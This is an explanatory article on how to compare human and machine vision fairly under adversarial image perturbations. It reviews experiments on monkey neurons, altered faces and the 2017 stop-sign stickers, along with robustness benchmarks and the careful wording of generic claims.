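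On average, a perturbation with a norm of 4, or between 2 and 3 grey levels per value, was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. At a norm of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for natural pictures of their preferred category. The altered pictures usually did not look like that category to a human viewer.

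Guo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why perception nevertheless seems stable. Object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many cells or at a later stage. Combining cells could work by simple averaging. If a decision depended equally on 100 sites and a perturbation shifted one of them by three standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.03 of a site's standard deviation.

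An attacker could try to shift many sites together, and Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did this on a small scale. In three monkeys, they recorded from about ten sites at a time, fitted a model overnight and showed new, perturbed pictures the next day. They typically shifted the group's activity by 2.7 standard deviations in a chosen direction, while a single site's normal range spans about four. The perturbations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers.

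The researchers did not test what the monkeys saw. The inferior temporal cortex has about 10 million neurons, so controlling ten sites may have little effect on perception. The researchers also suggest that many different patterns of activity may correspond to the same perception, in which case a large change in the cells' activity would not necessarily make an animal see a different object.

To compare neural responses with human judgments, Yuan and colleagues altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and noise to look like a human face. They recorded from face-selective cells in two monkeys and asked people online to classify the same pictures, without a strict time limit. At the highest level of change, perturbations computed on a network fitted to 22 neurons in one monkey made people classify human faces as monkey faces 64% of the time. The perturbations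 computed on the 14 networks were generally ineffective on both people and the monkeys' cells.

For the other two alterations, blending in a real face worked best, with success rates of 77% and 94%. The table gives the typical change per pixel at which half the pictures would be misclassified, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that Yuan and colleagues report. The figures for people are for whichever method worked best on them, and those for the networks are for perturbations computed on those networks.

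| Alteration | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 grey levels | 1.4 grey levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 grey levels | 2.1 grey levels |
| Noise to human face | 8 grey levels | 73 grey levels |

In the first two rows, the mean squared error was more than 100 times lower for networks than for people. Squaring exaggerates the gap, and the typical change per pixel was only 11 to 19 times smaller for networks. Yuan and colleagues also think the ratio is probably too high, since they could optimise pictures for networks much more easily than for people.

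The last row seems to reverse the usual result, but its figures can't settle whether people are easier to fool than the networks. People readily see faces in random patterns, and noise contains no competing object. However, the networks' figure of 73 grey levels mostly reflects a poor search for perturbations. Replacing the noise with the closest human face would have fooled the networks every time, with a change of only about 43 grey levels, and blending in a real face misled them more often than the computed perturbations did. The networks also had to prefer "human face" to 1,000 other categories, whereas people were told to look for faces. The estimate of 8 grey levels for people is uncertain because it lies below the smallest change tested. People may still be the easier target when an alteration resembles something they are quick to see.

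Guo and colleagues object that the changes in this experiment were plainly visible. Their norms were between about 21 and 43 on the scale used for the dog-and-crab pictures. Guo and colleagues note that above about 20, an attacker can mislead people without a model, simply by pasting in part of another object. The results for faces are therefore good evidence about visible alterations but provide little evidence about faint ones.

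### Are more human-like models harder to attack?

If human vision has some general property that makes it robust, models that resemble human vision more closely should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 118 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used 106 benchmarks. Some compare models with recordings from primate brains or with human behaviour, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They then attacked each model with budgets of a quarter, a half and one grey level.

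Average scores were poor predictors of robustness. Similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robustness between models. Similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and had no statistically reliable relationship with robustness at larger ones. Task benchmarks accounted for up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Several of these measure whether a model follows an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues conclude that the best predictors assess a preference for texture over shape, but these tests give higher scores to models that follow shape. Their results are compatible, then, with the idea that relying on shape protects people. However, they are only correlations, and a training method could increase both robustness and reliance on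 shape without one causing the other.

The comparison also leaves out seven models whose first stage simulates V1, because the attack program could not run on them. Earlier work reported that such models were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the weaker attacks used in that work made the models seem more robust than they are.

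## How can the difference between people and machines be stated accurately?

An accurate comparison specifies the people, the machine and its date, the alteration and its size, the viewing conditions, the task, and how error is measured. The claim "Humans are robust and machines are not" specifies none of these, so nobody can tell which experiment would count against it. The table gives six claims from the research described so far, each with one detail missing.

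| Missing detail | The claim without it | What the detail changes |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Children overlook wrong words in a familiar logo | Fits five-year-olds who hardly read; better readers of the same age look at the wrong words more often |
| The machine and its date | Altering a stop sign defeats sign-recognition software | True of a small classifier in 2017; in a 2024 study of production cars, 28 of 30 tests had no effect |
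| The alteration and its size | A computed change makes people see another animal | True of most answers at about 20 grey levels; at 2, people followed the networks in 52 choices out of 100, where guessing gives 50 |
| The viewing conditions | Drivers notice a stop sign that is in view | When signs were visible only briefly, drivers noticed more of them near junctions than in the middle of a block |
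| The task | People can guess what a network calls a meaningless pattern | They matched it 74% of the time with two labels to choose from and 10% with 48 |
| The measure of error | Stickers fooled the classifier in all 15 photographs | True of its first answer; "Stop" was among its top two answers in 13 of the 15 |

Researchers used to score machines generously. Wichmann and Geirhos note that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 16.4%, but an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. A person who gives one answer per picture faces a stricter test.

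Whether a network is found to resemble people can depend on the measure. When Reznik and colleagues counted only matching answers, none of the four networks they had targeted agreed with people more often than chance. When they also considered how confident the people and the networks were, two of the four showed a weak resemblance, scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match.

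### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists who study infants distinguish competence (what a creature knows) from performance (what it does on a particular test). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer than usual at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They seem to expect the object to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with networks should also distinguish competence from performance.

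The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they put a model of the retina in front of their networks. They can give people a machine's limitation, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and children with toys.

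Human limitations matter because some perturbations are too small to change any value on an ordinary screen. A person looking at the screen sees the original picture, so her correct answer is no evidence that her visual system resists the perturbation. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how brain-like a model is.

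*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the best example of adapting the task. It re-examines a 2016 study by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the scores of machine vision programs on the same images fell by only 0.14. Ullman's group concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked.

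But the group had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose them by testing a network instead, the network's score fell by 0.99. Both people and the network therefore have a sharp limit, but they reach it on different crops. The two figures don't show that the network's limit is sharper, because a share of people is not quite comparable to the probability that a single network assigned to the right label.

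### Four more checks

Funke and colleagues recommend aligning the test conditions for people and machines and isolating the property being studied. They also recommend separating what is sufficient for a task from what is necessary, testing whether a result holds under other conditions, and not judging machines by human habits.

People and networks differ in many ways, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one property. If a network with feedback connections outperforms one without them, feedback helped that network on that task. It doesn't follow that people succeed because of feedback, since they have also had a lifetime of looking at things.

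In 2018, Kim and colleagues reported that nine convolutional networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes in a picture were the same. People needed about six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network still failed after a million. Kim and colleagues suggested that feedback was probably important for such tasks. Firestone thought the result probably reflected a deep difference between people and machines, because neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain it.

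Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a deeper network without feedback, on 28,000 pictures, and it did well on these problems, so they can be solved without feedback. Firestone mentions this solution but calls it inefficient, and with only 1,000 training pictures the network did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones. People and networks may still differ in how fast they learn. But the claim that "networks cannot tell same from different" was only ever true of certain small networks, and it would not have needed correcting if the writer had named them.

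Funke and colleagues give training networks on pictures with altered textures as an example of a result that may not carry over. This training made the networks more robust to common distortions such as noise and blur, but it would be unlikely to protect them against adversarial perturbations. It is therefore imprecise to call a system "robust" without naming what it is robust to.

Equal or better accuracy is weak evidence that a machine sees as people do. To show how people can wrongly assume that a machine solves a task as they would, researchers trained a network to tell whether an outline made of straight lines was closed. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people, but its accuracy fell almost to guessing when the lines changed colour or width, which suggests that it did not trace the outline as a person would. Another network, which could use only patches of 33 by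 33 pixels, still reached nearly 90%, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line.

### Reporting the human side

Tests of AI models often include a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same task. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argued in general for measuring those scores carefully. The more recent standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers reports on what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, but its rules for human baselines would suit vision research just as well.

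| What the standard asks for | Why it would matter here |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | Three adults took part in each of the Bern experiments on noisy pictures |
| Their qualifications and recruitment | The three raters of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures belonged to the research team |
| Human scores, in a measure comparable with the model's | "98% of participants beat chance" and "74% average agreement" describe the same answers |
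| Test conditions | People in the 2018 experiment saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second |
| Important differences from the AI's test | Drivers have to find a sign, but the classifiers of 2017 received it already cropped |
| A reason, if there is no human baseline | The 2017 sticker experiment had none |

AI developers don't yet follow such rules consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many of the recommended details were given inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. The machine's exact version also matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers that evaluate AI, partly because new versions of language models tend to appear within weeks.

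When human performance hasn't been measured, writers tend to compare the machine with an imaginary person who is always attentive and never wrong, as they clearly do in the popular remark about the stop sign. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human ability.

Reznik and colleagues reported their sample well, but it was narrow. They admitted only US residents aged 18 to 50 whose first language was English and who had normal or corrected vision and no colour-vision deficiency. This left out children, older adults and people who confuse red with green, who are among those most likely to have trouble with a faded sign.

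The researchers also excluded 4 of the 64 participants for careless answers, based partly on whether they answered differently when they saw a picture again. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it can also remove honest viewers who changed their minds, which would slightly raise the agreement among the rest.

### When difficulty changes the answer

How closely a network resembles people can depend on how difficult the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that researchers should measure a distortion by how much it impairs people, because settings such as "blur 5" and "noise 0.2" have no common scale. They convert each person's accuracy p to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and then calculate

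difficulty score = (average logit with the distortion − average logit without it) ÷ standard deviation without it.

Suppose people typically get 95% of clean pictures right, a logit of 2.94, and the standard deviation is 0.5. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 80% (a logit of 1.39) scores −3.1, and one that lowers it to 50% (a logit of 0) scores −5.9. Distortions that look quite different, such as a blur and a filter that leaves only fine edges, can be equally hard by this measure.

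Xu and colleagues applied this to existing data on 65 distortion settings and sorted the settings into groups by difficulty. They then measured how closely networks' errors matched people's, relative to how closely people's errors matched one another's. Convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers (networks built on self-attention) did on moderately difficult pictures, but less like people on harder ones. (The preprint's introduction reverses this result, but the abstract and detailed results agree with the version given here.) Vision-language models ranked high at both levels, but no network came close to the agreement among people.

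Whether "transformers see more like us" is true therefore depends on how difficult the test is. The rankings are provisional because each setting had only four human participants, the vision-language models were early ones such as CLIP, and the distortions were not adversarial.

At the hardest level, people were only guessing, and Xu and colleagues left those pictures out of the comparison with networks. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied similar pictures by reversing the usual attack. Borji's program makes a large change to a picture, with a norm above a set minimum, but keeps the network's answer the same. The table shows the share of correct answers on 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The column for another network gives results for one that the program did not use in its search.

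| Minimum norm | Typical change in grey levels | Network under attack | Another network | People | People, with random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 100% | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 100% | 64% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 74 | 100% | 48.5% | 8% | 5% |

So a network can keep giving a picture the same label well beyond the point where people can recognise the object, but its 100% score was guaranteed because Borji used only pictures on which the search had succeeded. The other network lost the label on about half of the most heavily altered pictures, so the result doesn't show that machines in general can recognise what people can't. The human figures come from five people, with 12 to 19 judgements in each of these three rows, and don't suggest that the computed change impaired people's recognition more than random noise did.

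### What "humans are robust" tells a reader

"Humans are robust" is a generic, a sentence that describes a group without specifying how many of its members it covers. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, explain that a generic can be true despite exceptions, unlike a sentence with "all", which a single counterexample disproves. A driver who misreads a sign therefore doesn't refute "humans are robust", and it is hard to say what evidence would.

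Clelland and Haigh also describe experiments with invented animals. These suggest that people need very little evidence to accept a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers". Yet students in such experiments took generics to apply to almost every member of the group. So a writer may accept "humans are robust" after reading about a few dozen adults, and a reader may take it to cover nearly everyone.

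Scientists often write this way. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, analysed nearly 1,150 psychology articles, and UC Santa Cruz (2019) reports that 89% of the summaries contained generic language. The researchers also tested readers and, according to a summary on TheScienceBreaker, found that subtle cues such as the present tense, or the absence of a phrase like "some people", affected how important readers judged a finding to be.

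Writers can't rely on readers to supply the missing limits either. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret sentences that leave those limits out.

Often a small change in wording is enough to make a claim accurate. Maureen Callanan, one of the researchers on the 2019 study, contrasts "what 5-year-olds do" with "what the 5-year-olds in this study did". She adds that most research in her field is based on white, middle-class children. The logo experiments with Chinese kindergarten children are an exception, but their findings are also about particular children and particular logos.

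### Four sentences put to the test

The 2017 experiment had no human participants, so it can't establish that "humans are not fooled by stickers on a stop sign." That claim also applies to every person, sticker and viewing condition, even a sticker that hides the sign's outline or a glimpse at dusk. It leaves unclear whether a driver who never notices the sign counts as fooled.

The claim that "even a toddler would recognise it" relies on logo experiments whose participants were mostly three to five years old, which is older than toddlers, and none of them saw a stickered stop sign. The word "even" also suggests that the task is easy for anyone older, although letters may distract a child who can't read less than they distract a reader.

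Adults misidentify some computed pictures, but an accurate comparison with networks also has to account for how large the changes were and how often they worked. Very faint changes, for example, sway people's choices only slightly but a network's strongly. People and networks also tend to make mistakes on different pictures, so they would still differ even if their error rates were equal.

"Machines cannot read altered signs" generalizes from the failures of particular programs to all programs. In 2017, two ordinary detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs, and most later attacks on production cars failed. "Cannot" also implies that a program lacks the ability to recognize the sign, and one wrong first answer is weak evidence of that when the program's second answer is "Stop".

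| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Humans are not fooled by stickers on a stop sign | An adult who knows the sign and sees it clearly would almost certainly recognise it despite the 2017 stickers, though the experiment didn't test this |
| Even a toddler would recognise it | A child of three to five who already knows the stop sign would probably recognise it with a few stickers on, as long as the red octagon stays visible |
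| Humans are fooled too, so there is no difference | Some computed changes mislead people too, but they usually have to be much larger than those that fool ordinary networks |
| Machines cannot read altered signs | Some systems miss or mislabel some altered signs, and an alteration that defeats one system often has no effect on another |

### A short version and a full one

For a general reader, three sentences are enough:

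In 2017, a few stickers made a small research image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An adult with a clear view would almost certainly still see a stop sign, although other altered pictures do mislead people. Similar attacks usually failed in tests on four production cars.

A paper should give the details that would let somebody repeat the comparison or disagree with it:

Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put computed stickers on one stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. LISA-CNN, which classified 17 types of American sign from hand-cropped images of 32 by 32 pixels, gave "Speed Limit 45" as its top answer for every photograph of the stickered sign and "Stop" for every photograph of the bare sign. The experiment had no human participants and no control stickers. We expect that adults who know the sign and have normal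 or corrected vision would nearly always identify the stickered sign correctly if they saw it in daylight, had no time limit and named it in their own words, but we know of no study that measured this. We make no claim about young children, brief glimpses, larger alterations or other recognition systems.

A rough generalisation is good enough when the details it omits are unlikely to change what the reader does with it. A teacher explaining that image classifiers can fail in unexpected ways can say that people easily recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A road authority deciding how soon to clean a vandalised sign needs to know how far away drivers with weaker eyesight can recognise it, both by day and at night. A carmaker needs results for its own software version, not just for the 2017 classifier or another company's car.
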